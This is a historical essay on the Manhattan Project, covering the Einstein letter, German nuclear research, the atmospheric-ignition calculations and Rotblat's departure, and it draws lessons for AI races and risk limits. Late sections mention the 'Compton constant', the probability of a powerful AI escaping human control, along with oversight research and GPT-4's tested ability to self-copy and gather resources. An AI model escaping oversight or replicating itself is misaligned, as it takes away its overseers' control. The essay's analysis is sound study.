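In the summer of 1939, Szilard was trying both to keep fission results from German physicists and to interest the American government in them. He and Einstein wrote a letter to President Roosevelt. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, delivered it on 11 October, six weeks into the war. Many people now describe this letter as the start of the Manhattan Project. Some who work on AI risk also regard it as a tragic error, because Germany turned out not to be building a bomb.

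### What Einstein asked for

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project* includes the full text of the letter, in which Einstein asked for less than that title suggests. He proposed that Roosevelt choose a trusted person, perhaps serving unofficially, to stay in contact with the physicists working on chain reactions. This person would keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore, and speed up the experiments by finding money from private donors and equipment from industrial laboratories. The Library of Congress (2020) fairly describes this last request as a backhanded appeal for funding, but Einstein did not ask the government to build a weapon.

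Einstein was also unsure that a weapon was possible. He thought a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium almost certain, but powerful bombs "much less certain". A bomb carried into a port by ship might destroy the port, though it would probably be too heavy for an aircraft. Only the letter's last paragraph concerned Germany, which had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines. Einstein suggested this was because the son of a senior German official, von Weizsäcker, worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating the American experiments.

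Roosevelt replied on 19 October that he had set up a committee of civilians and military officers. The Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), calls this "merely the first decision among many". Einstein also described it as a beginning when he wrote to Roosevelt again in 1945 to introduce Szilard. He recalled in *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* that the President had appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs and so started the government's activity in the field.

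The Uranium Committee spent almost nothing before Bush took it over. Wellerstein (2014) writes in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 the committee had concluded that atomic bombs were possible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon. He thinks that if nothing had changed after that, the United States would probably not have had a bomb by the summer of 1945.

### The British calculation

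The Americans were pessimistic partly because physicists assumed that a bomb would need slow neutrons, since these work best in a reactor. But a reaction that relies on slow neutrons takes too long. As Ord explains, the heat of the first fissions would push the uranium apart before the reaction had gone far, and the bomb would fizzle.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, solved the problem in March 1940. If the uranium-235 is nearly pure, fast neutrons can sustain the reaction without being slowed down, and most of the energy comes out before the metal flies apart. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, note that the two men apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days and badly underestimated how much uranium-235 a bomb needs. But the essential physics was right, and officials could act on it. Frisch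 and Peierls described a bomb that an aircraft could carry, whereas Einstein had warned of one that might need a ship.

Opponents of an AI race sometimes quote the memorandum for its moral warning. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* cites Frisch and Peierls's view that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon". But in the same memorandum they argued that Britain should start work as fast as possible, because no shelter would protect people from a German bomb and only the threat of a similar weapon could deter its use.

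The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea, and in July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Briggs filed the report away. Oliphant's visit brought it back to attention, partly because American opinion was already shifting. According to Popp and colleagues, Compton's committee still assumed slow neutrons in its first report, in May 1941, but in July Lawrence raised the possibility of a fast-neutron bomb made from plutonium. In Wellerstein's account, Bush, Lawrence and Compton then took control of the uranium work away from Briggs's committee and turned it into a serious weapons effort.

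Roosevelt approved the faster investigation on 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit. By Ord's figures, the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years as in the first three.

The letter was probably not vital to the bomb project, since the decision of 1941 rested on a British estimate and on lobbying by Americans whom Bush trusted. The Nuclear Museum says there is "no doubt" that it was vital, and points to the committee that followed. Wellerstein replies, more convincingly, that Roosevelt had already heard about the possibility of fission, that he might have set up such a committee anyway, and that a bomb project may not have needed one. The letter probably helped Fermi and Szilard get some early money for graphite. Because of it, there was also an American official responsible for reading the MAUD report when it arrived, but he put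 the report away.

### How the letter became the beginning

In August 2026 Michael Posner, who directs a centre on business and human rights at New York University, compared AI researchers with the atomic scientists in a Forbes article, *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* He wrote that Szilard and Einstein encouraged the government to develop a nuclear weapons programme before Germany did, and that their letter "precipitated the launch of the Manhattan Project". The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity*, by the political scientist John Mark Hansen, says the letter launched the crash course and calls it the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility. Time dates the start of the project to Einstein's signing of the letter. DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*, a National Archives page for teachers,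 also says that people credit the letter with launching the project.

The government helped create this story. After Hiroshima, officials slipped the letter into many early copies of Smyth's official account. Wellerstein sees this as self-justification, because few people could object to the bomb if the world's most famous pacifist had thought it necessary. Einstein had no part in the actual work. In late 1941 Bush considered asking him to help with a problem in separating uranium, but decided against it, partly because officials did not think him politically reliable.

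Einstein's regret is also often quoted out of context. Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997) reports that he called the letter the greatest mistake of his life. According to the chemist Linus Pauling, who noted down the remark in 1954, Einstein added that the danger of the Germans making the bomb had been some justification. He told others that he would "have never lifted a finger" had he known that Germany would fail.

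Einstein's signature on the 1939 letter led to a meeting and a weak committee. The full programme followed two years later, when physicists gave administrators a specific design and a date by which it could be ready. This history offers AI researchers a different lesson from the popular version, in which a famous scientist signs a warning and the programme follows. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence. The events of 1941 support that claim, though they show scientists using their influence to get a weapon built.

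### What Germany did

Germany did start early. Officials called a first group of scientists together in April 1939, and when war broke out the Army Ordnance Office took over the work, which became known as the Uranium Club. By the summer of 1940 its members knew that a bomb might be made from plutonium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the official's son Einstein had mentioned, had suggested making one from element 93, which decays too quickly. According to Popp and colleagues, the Berkeley paper of June 1940 corrected his mistake by showing that element 93 turns into the long-lived element 94, plutonium.

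The Germans did almost nothing with this knowledge. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, the Army stopped all research that would not produce results it could use during the war. It reviewed the uranium project the following February. The introduction and conclusion of its report praise element 94 as an explosive, but the technical chapters, based on 140 secret papers, record no work on it or on how a bomb would function. The Army handed the project back to the civilian Reich Research Council. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the minister of munitions, became convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead.

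German reactor research had roughly kept pace with American research until about then. Heisenberg's group in Leipzig saw neutrons multiply in a test reactor in about May 1942, and Fermi's group in Chicago did so in June or July. But the American effort was already far larger, as these figures from Popp and colleagues show.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Main materials in the mid-1942 test reactor | 32,000 kg of graphite, plus uranium | 140 kg of heavy water and 570 kg of uranium |
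| Most uranium in any reactor experiment by the end of 1942 | About 5,600 kg of metal and 36,000 kg of oxide | About 6,800 kg of oxide |
| Cyclotrons running in 1939 | 9 | None, apart from a very small accelerator |
| Total cost of the wartime programme | About $2 billion | About 10 million marks ($4 million at the 1940 rate) |

Before anyone had a working reactor, cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, were the only way to make enough plutonium to study.

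Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means. They think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, though with a very low probability, if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. At that point Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon. Popp and colleagues also reject the claim, reported by Physics World, that German scientists tested a device combining fission and fusion late in the war, because they consider a bomb of that type impossible.

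### Did the physicists refuse?

In the 1950s, the journalist Robert Jungk's book *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* popularised the suggestion that Germany failed to build the bomb because Heisenberg and his colleagues had kept it from Hitler on moral grounds. If this were true, it would be a strong precedent for engineers who hope to stop a dangerous project from within by doing less than they could.

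After Germany surrendered, the British interned ten of its leading nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The New York Review of Books published an edited selection of the transcripts after their release in 1992. The scientists heard about Hiroshima on the evening of 6 August 1945, and some of them at first refused to believe it. Their discussion shows that Heisenberg had not properly worked out the critical mass of uranium-235. He claimed he had always known that a bomb could run on fast neutrons, but Popp and colleagues find no German work on the subject. These gaps make it unlikely that the German physicists knew how to make a bomb and chose to withhold it.

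The moral explanation appears in the transcripts from that same evening, when Weizsäcker suggested that the physicists had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn said that he did not believe this, though he was glad they had failed. Jungk later regretted spreading the story.

Some evidence suggests reluctance among the German physicists. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, and the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept members of the Uranium Club from using the one in Paris. They may have wanted to protect foreign colleagues or to keep the machines out of the war effort. The historian Mark Walker, who wrote the first thorough studies of the German papers, thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply, because nobody attempted the calculation that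 Frisch and Peierls had done in days. They wonder whether German physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, but admit that we will never know. The evidence fits a lack of initiative better than a refusal, since nobody is known to have asked the physicists for a bomb design and they did not offer one.

### What the Allies knew

The Allies had some reassuring evidence quite early. Peierls read the German physics journals during the first years of the war, reasoning that a crash programme would occupy the country's best physicists. He found them publishing on other subjects and concluded that Germany had no large project. In late 1941 Klaus Fuchs, then working with Peierls, examined a German paper on separating isotopes and thought it had little practical use. German journals printed some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by members of the Uranium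 Club. Soviet scientists also concluded that Germany had no large project, based on a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published.

But published papers could be meant to deceive. Fuchs warned that the isotope paper might be a "blind". In March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to caution a Manhattan Project security officer that the great ignorance apparent in a German article might be feigned. Popp and colleagues think no prudent intelligence officer would have taken such articles as proof.

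Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) presents the writer Peter Watson's stronger claim that Washington might never have built the bomb if Britain had shared what it learned in the summer of 1942. British intelligence had found that Germany was sending its heavy water to several separate sites, at least one of them purely academic, which suggested research rather than production. Watson's claim seems unlikely, because Roosevelt had approved the faster effort in October 1941 and its expansion in June 1942. A report about heavy water also could not show what Germany might decide the following year. Preston (2017), a Columbia University paper on Allied intelligence, emphasises how fragmentary each source was and concludes that the Allies became certain about the German programme only shortly before Germany surrendered.

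Groves set up the Alsos Mission to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. Its agents followed the Allied armies into Europe, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific head. In Strasbourg in late November 1944, Goudsmit read papers that Weizsäcker had left behind and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to making one. The mission later collected about 400 secret reports and found no trace of even the first stages of bomb development.

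### Was it a mistake to race?

Belfield (2022) draws on these facts in *Are you really in a race?*, an influential Effective Altruism Forum essay for people who work on AI. Belfield argues that well-meaning scientists started a sprint because they wrongly believed that a totalitarian rival was sprinting too. In Belfield's view, the United States would not have made such an effort without the scientists' advocacy and labour, so their main effect was that nuclear weapons arrived earlier, perhaps by a decade. Belfield adds that if the bomb had arrived after Stalin died in 1953, there might have been a better chance of controlling it. The essay's second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 they found that it had four, while the United States had about forty.

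Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Belfield worries that AI researchers will one day see an "AGI gap" and support a sprint to build it. He advises them to check that they really are in a race, be suspicious of demands for secrecy, and not give up their power too easily.

Belfield is wrong to write that the 1939 letter called for a Manhattan Project, and his timeline omits the British work. His claim about advocacy still holds if we replace Einstein with Oliphant, Lawrence and Compton. His estimate of a decade is harder to defend. He doubts that a peacetime government would have paid for such a project, but plutonium was a cheaper route to a bomb. By Popp and colleagues' figures, the plutonium works at Hanford cost about $390 million to the end of 1945 and Los Alamos about $74 million, together less than a quarter of the project's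 total. A peacetime government might have found that much within a few years, especially once it feared the Soviet Union.

One of several readers who objected in the comments thought that Belfield was relying on hindsight, since in 1941 it was quite possible that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first. The evidence of the time supports this objection. German chemists had discovered fission, the German Army had a secret uranium project, and Germany had occupied Norway, which had the world's only large heavy-water plant. Then the MAUD Committee reported that a bomb was possible within the war. Even a modest chance of a German monopoly was a strong reason to start, by the same reasoning that led Rabi to take Fermi's ten per cent seriously. Belfield concedes that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", given what they knew when they decided.

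Another reader pointed out that two examples cannot show that people usually overestimate their rivals, and that Belfield himself mentions a case of underestimation. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build a bomb, and it took four. Belfield answered that he meant the essay as a cautionary tale, not as evidence of a general pattern.

The stronger criticism of the scientists concerns what they did later. The project began out of fear of Germany, and it continued even though that reason had largely gone by the end of 1944. Its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in the middle of that year, and the first Hanford reactor had started in September. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the cost was so high that "there could be no question but to continue", and the war with Japan supplied a new purpose. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left after learning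 that Germany had no bomb project, and almost nobody followed him. One of Belfield's readers concluded that people who have invested heavily in a race are slow to abandon it, even after learning they have no rival. Belfield agreed that stopping a sprint is probably harder than declining to begin one.

His advice to check whether a race exists therefore matters at least as much after a programme starts as before. The Allies could learn a lot from German journals, and Belfield suggests looking for similar signs in AI, such as whether leading researchers stop publishing and where the large computing centres are. But intelligence is useful only if someone is prepared to act on it. Before an AI programme grows to the size of the Manhattan Project, with its 125,000 employees, anyone who joined because of a rival would do well to agree on what happens if that rival drops out.

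### The calls for a Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that this was one of 32 proposals and that the commission wanted the Pentagon involved. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) linked the idea to a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

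The Energy Department, which descends from the civilian commission that inherited the Army's bomb plants, took up the comparison. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that the department's secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That spring the department used social media to call for a new Manhattan Project. In November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science through the national laboratories. The department says the mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Wright again invoked the Manhattan Project, this time alongside the Apollo programme.

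In July 2026 federal agencies committed over $5 billion to Genesis across 278 projects, Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. By October it had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

These calls draw mainly on the years from 1942 to 1945, when the government had settled on one weapon and paid whatever it cost. Genesis has little in common with that. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, observes that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26". Genesis's budget is also much smaller. By Belfield's figure, the bomb project took 0.4 per cent of American output in its peak year, which he converted to about $84 billion in 2022. The entire $5 billion for Genesis is about six per cent of that.

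The commission's proposal is closer to the original, since it names a single goal and a rival. But it leaves out that Roosevelt committed to a faster effort only after the British had worked out, in 1940 and 1941, what kind of bomb was possible and when it could be ready. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, which describes a result without saying how to reach it. In describing a race, the commission also assumes that China is making a comparably fast effort. American officials assumed the same about Germany in 1941, with less chance to check it.

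## The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer travelled by train from California to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, the head of the Met Lab, at his holiday house on a lake. He told Compton that an atomic bomb might set off the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the sea. Fear of a German bomb was driving the American project, but Compton wrote in a memoir, which Ord quotes, that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

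The physicists did the calculations and went on to build the bomb. Some people now cite the episode as proof that scientists will knowingly risk everyone's lives, and others as proof that scientists can rule out a catastrophe by calculation. Still others say that Compton set a limit of three chances in a million, and that AI companies should set one too.

### Teller's question

At a meeting in Berkeley, about eight physicists were discussing whether the heat of a fission bomb could make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, undergo fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Edward Teller asked whether the same heat might make the air react. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that fuse also release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction would spread.

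In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled working on the problem while Oppenheimer was away seeing Compton. Bethe estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei would overcome the electrical repulsion between them, and found a reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer on his return. In Christopher Nolan's film, Oppenheimer discusses the danger with Einstein instead of Compton. Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024) calls such a meeting improbable because Einstein knew little about nuclear reactions.

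### Why the reaction dies out

The fullest account of the physics is a secret report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote at Los Alamos in August 1946. They reasoned that a reaction can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than the region loses heat.

The heat comes mainly from pairs of nitrogen nuclei, which can turn into magnesium and a fast helium nucleus. The helium nucleus collides with other nuclei and heats them. But some of the energy also passes to electrons, and when a fast electron swerves near a nucleus it gives off X-rays. Air at these temperatures is transparent to X-rays, so they escape and take the energy with them. The three physicists compared the two rates in what they called a safety factor:

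*S* = energy lost to radiation per second / energy released by fusion per second

If *S* is greater than 1 at every temperature, a patch of burning air always cools down.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They used a cross-section of 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that nuclei fuse whenever they touch. They also assumed that every reaction produced 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the most that the magnesium reaction could yield, and that all of this energy stayed where it was released.

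Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. They were thousands of times greater at the lower temperatures, but the ratio fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The helium nuclei travel about 57 metres before they stop, so a fireball with a smaller radius would lose them and the energy it needed to keep going. To heat a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium and put all the energy into the air. The three thought that at most one per cent of the energy would be available, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. The bomb used in the Trinity test, in New Mexico in July 1945, split about one kilogram.

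A larger fireball would also lose energy through X-rays, which collide with electrons as they cross a large volume of hot air and carry off some of the electrons' energy. This process is related to the scattering effect for which Compton had won the Nobel Prize. By the report's estimate, it would stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

Bethe (1946) had given the public a simpler version that March in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A bomb contains much inert material, which absorbs heat, so the surrounding air or water reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of the Sun, by Bethe's figure, is at 20 million, and even there carbon would take millions of years to burn. The Sun stays hot because its radiation takes so long to escape. A small volume of hot water on Earth would lose its heat at once, and at the Sun's temperature it would lose at least 10²⁶ times as much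 heat as even the likeliest reactions would produce. Bethe's margin is much larger than 1.6 because he was describing temperatures nearer to those a bomb can produce.

### What they knew before the test

LA-602 is dated thirteen months after Trinity, so it could not have reassured anyone in July 1945. Before the test, the physicists had Bethe's 1942 estimate and Konopinski's further calculations at Los Alamos. References survive to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. The earlier argument was probably much the same as LA-602's, but it rested on theory alone. Wiescher and Langanke point out that without measured reaction rates nobody could strictly call ignition impossible. Teller admitted in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

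Before the test, Fermi took bets on whether the bomb would burn up the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe said this was a joke to relieve the tension, and that he himself worried only that the bomb would fail to go off properly. But James Conant, a member of the Top Policy Group, had not done the calculations, and when the flash lasted longer than he had expected, his first thought was that the atmosphere had caught fire.

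In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the physicists who took the measurements, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the figures mattered. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

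### Three in a million

The famous figure of three in a million first appeared in 1959, in an article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote for *The American Weekly* after interviewing Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. In Buck's paraphrase, Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved to be more than "approximately three in one million". The calculated chance was "slightly less", and the project continued.

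Compton's memoir, published three years earlier, recounts the same conversation with Oppenheimer but gives no odds. In it, he says that making the bomb depended on a firm conclusion that it could not explode the air or the sea. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, searched LA-602 for the source of the odds and found neither an estimate of risk nor anything from which to derive one. The safety factor is a ratio of two rates of energy flow and cannot be converted into a probability.

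Bethe denied the figure whenever it came up. In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated it in the *Bulletin*, and Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". But he gave different accounts of who had invented the figure. In his reply to Dudley, he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000, when Kent asked him through an intermediary, he suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

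Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the human race. Compton died in 1962, so he had only three years to correct it, but Kent may well be right. Compton could easily have chosen a very small number to convey "practically impossible" to a novelist. The figure would then reflect what he thought tolerable, or how he talked, rather than a calculation.

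Taken literally, the figure is not very small. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and three millionths of that is 6,900, so in expected deaths a test with that risk was as bad as one certain to kill 6,900 people. The war was killing tens of thousands of people a day, so someone who believed that the bomb would end it even a day sooner could have thought the risk worth taking. But this calculation counts only people alive at the time, not those who would have been born later. Kent calculates that even without counting future people, a risk of global catastrophe would have to stay below about one in 10¹⁵ a year to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, and Buck's figure is three billion times higher.

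Some later versions reverse the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, both in the article with Bethe's interview and in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. The Guardian made the same mistake in May 2025, in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. This makes the risk one-ninth of Buck's figure and reduces the expected deaths to about 770.

### Known gamble or proof of safety

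In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in a comment on the petition "Pacing the Frontier" that Manhattan Project scientists had thought they might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but ran their test anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take similar risks. That fear may be justified, but this account of the Manhattan Project is wrong. The worry concerned nitrogen, and the theorists who raised it in 1942 had satisfied themselves well before 1945 that it would not ignite, so they did not see themselves as accepting a risk of extinction.

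The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* tells the story better. It opens with Fermi's wager but adds that Bethe had calculated that igniting the atmosphere was "almost certainly impossible".

That qualification also matters for the opposite retelling, in which the physicists proved that the risk was zero. Bethe came close to saying this in old age, but he and his colleagues were more careful in the 1940s. According to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Konopinski, Marvin and Teller acknowledged at the end that the atmosphere might burn in a more complicated way they had not analysed. They also noted that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis, they called further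 work "highly desirable".

Their caution concerned the reliability of the argument itself. Anyone who relies on a safety argument faces a total risk with two parts:

*P*(catastrophe) = *P*(sound) × *P*(catastrophe if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(catastrophe if flawed)

For atmospheric ignition, the first part was negligible. The second depends on how often physicists make serious mistakes in work of this kind, and how likely the air would be to ignite if they had made one. Suppose, for illustration, that the argument had one chance in a hundred of containing a serious flaw, and that a flaw would leave one chance in ten thousand of ignition. The total would then be one in a million. So someone could honestly have arrived at a figure like Compton's, but only by judging how reliable the physicists were, which Bethe left out when he called ignition impossible.

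### Who checked the work

Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously but objects to how they settled it. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations. The people who made them were building a weapon they thought their country needed, so they had a motive to find it safe. Ord also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough.

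Ord cites Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, as evidence that these scientists could get an important calculation wrong. The bomb's designers expected a yield of five or six megatons and got fifteen. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion. Lithium-7 turned out to contribute more. *Experiment in Annihilation*, written soon after the test, describes the radioactive poisoning of several hundred people. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, begins a talk on the dangers of artificial superintelligence with this test and says that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed.

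Ord argues that if everyone's survival depends on a calculation, we should want the chance of a major error in it to be less than one per cent. Los Alamos made a major calculation error in 1954, after years of further study of thermonuclear reactions, so Ord doubts that the scientists of 1945 met that standard.

The comparison with Castle Bravo is fair as a warning about experts, but it exaggerates the danger at Trinity. Castle Bravo's designers were predicting the actual yield, so any mistake could make the real yield higher than they predicted. LA-602 calculated an upper limit and pushed every doubtful quantity in the dangerous direction. A threefold error in the rate of fusion would have eliminated its margin of 1.6, but that margin applied only to a fireball that needed roughly a hundred million times the energy Trinity could supply.

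Leaving out a whole reaction is harder to guard against, and the 1946 report did leave one out. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction cannot ignite the air, but by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

Ord suggests two precautions that the project could have taken even in secret. A "red team" could have made the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a tiny remaining risk was too large. A second group of physicists could have worked on the problem separately, to see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons.

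Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, wrote to Bethe in March 1946, before the Navy's tests at Bikini. He said that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to someone outside the field. He was worried less about the explosion than about what the public would do to science if it learned that the safety argument was flimsy. Groves received a copy. The letter may have prompted LA-602, which followed five months later, but no document shows that it did.

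### The Compton constant

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), the physicist Max Tegmark and three co-authors at MIT study how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. They treat supervision as a game between unequal players and measure how the results depend on each player's general ability. The games include debating and finding hidden flaws in computer code. They then model a chain in which a trusted system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of the next.

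According to the Guardian, the paper defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate it rigorously before they build such a system, as Compton supposedly calculated the probability of igniting the atmosphere before Trinity.

Kent rejects the three-in-a-million figure but still argues that society should agree on acceptable risk limits before a hazardous experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. His main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Around 2000, some critics feared that it might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists who reviewed the danger calculated upper bounds on the risk, and their first draft described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such descriptions after Kent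 criticised them. They could hardly have called the margin comfortable if they had had to compare their result with a limit agreed beforehand.

The physicists of the 1940s never calculated a probability of extinction, though the anecdote wrongly suggests that they did and that AI companies need only do the same. They had something better, a physical mechanism with known ways of losing energy. They could assume the worst at each step and still find that the reaction died out. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. There is no agreed list of the ways a system could escape control, and no known quantity that must run out before it escapes.

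In 1946 Bethe explained that he trusted his result because experiments had always confirmed the theory behind it, and he was applying that theory to nuclei slower than those that physicists study in the laboratory. He advised much more caution about extrapolating to higher energies, "where new phenomena will certainly come in". Estimates of the Compton constant extrapolate upward, from games between existing models to systems more capable than any yet built. A company could still publish an estimate with its assumptions, and people might learn something from arguing about it. But a low estimate would not show that the system was safe as LA-602 showed that the air would not burn.

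The two fields use some similar wording. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that further research was needed to characterise the risks fully. Konopinski and his colleagues also asked for more research, but they had first shown that even their worst case fell far short of igniting the atmosphere, whereas OpenAI was reporting what testers had managed to get one model to do.

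AI developers can copy the scientists' procedure more easily than their calculation. In 1942 a physicist raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and within weeks the head of his laboratory had heard about it and others were checking whether it was real. Bethe added in 1946 that any improved bomb would need its own detailed examination before a test. Ord and Kent want the examination done by people who do not gain from a favourable answer, which neither Los Alamos nor Brookhaven arranged.

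## Leaving the project

A scientist who doubted the purpose of the bomb could also leave. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after hearing that Germany was not building a bomb. Lise Meitner, the Austrian physicist who had helped to explain fission, refused to join. People who write about AI now present both as models for researchers with doubts about their work. Neither decision slowed work on the bomb, though, and Rotblat's colleagues did not learn at the time why he had left.

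### How Rotblat joined

Rotblat had helped to start the work on the bomb. In Warsaw in early 1939 he detected the neutrons that fission releases and calculated that a chain reaction could explode in less than a microsecond. That spring he moved to Liverpool to work with James Chadwick. In August he went home to fetch his wife, Tola, and showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein. In 1989, in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, Rotblat recalled that Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the idea. Wertenstein would not advise him on whether to work on a bomb, but said that he would not do so himself. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and could not travel, so Rotblat returned to England alone, days before Germany invaded Poland, and never saw her again.

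The speed of the German victory persuaded Rotblat to start work. He reasoned that if Hitler had a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. Rotblat's experiments in Liverpool became part of the British study that helped convince the American government in 1941. When the British team moved to the United States, the rules required him to take British citizenship, but he refused because he meant to go back to Poland after the war. Groves made an exception, and Rotblat reached Los Alamos early in 1944.

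### Why he left

*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published in 1985, describes a dinner at the Chadwicks' house in March 1944 where Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany, and he felt he was betraying an ally. Niels Bohr also talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race after the war.

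Some historians have wondered whether Groves really said this. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown thought the story plausible. Wellerstein agrees, but finds it a little "too perfect". Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy since about two weeks after he took charge. Rotblat stayed for about nine months after the dinner. Shortly before he died in 2005, he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books that the remark had shocked him but was not what finally made him leave.

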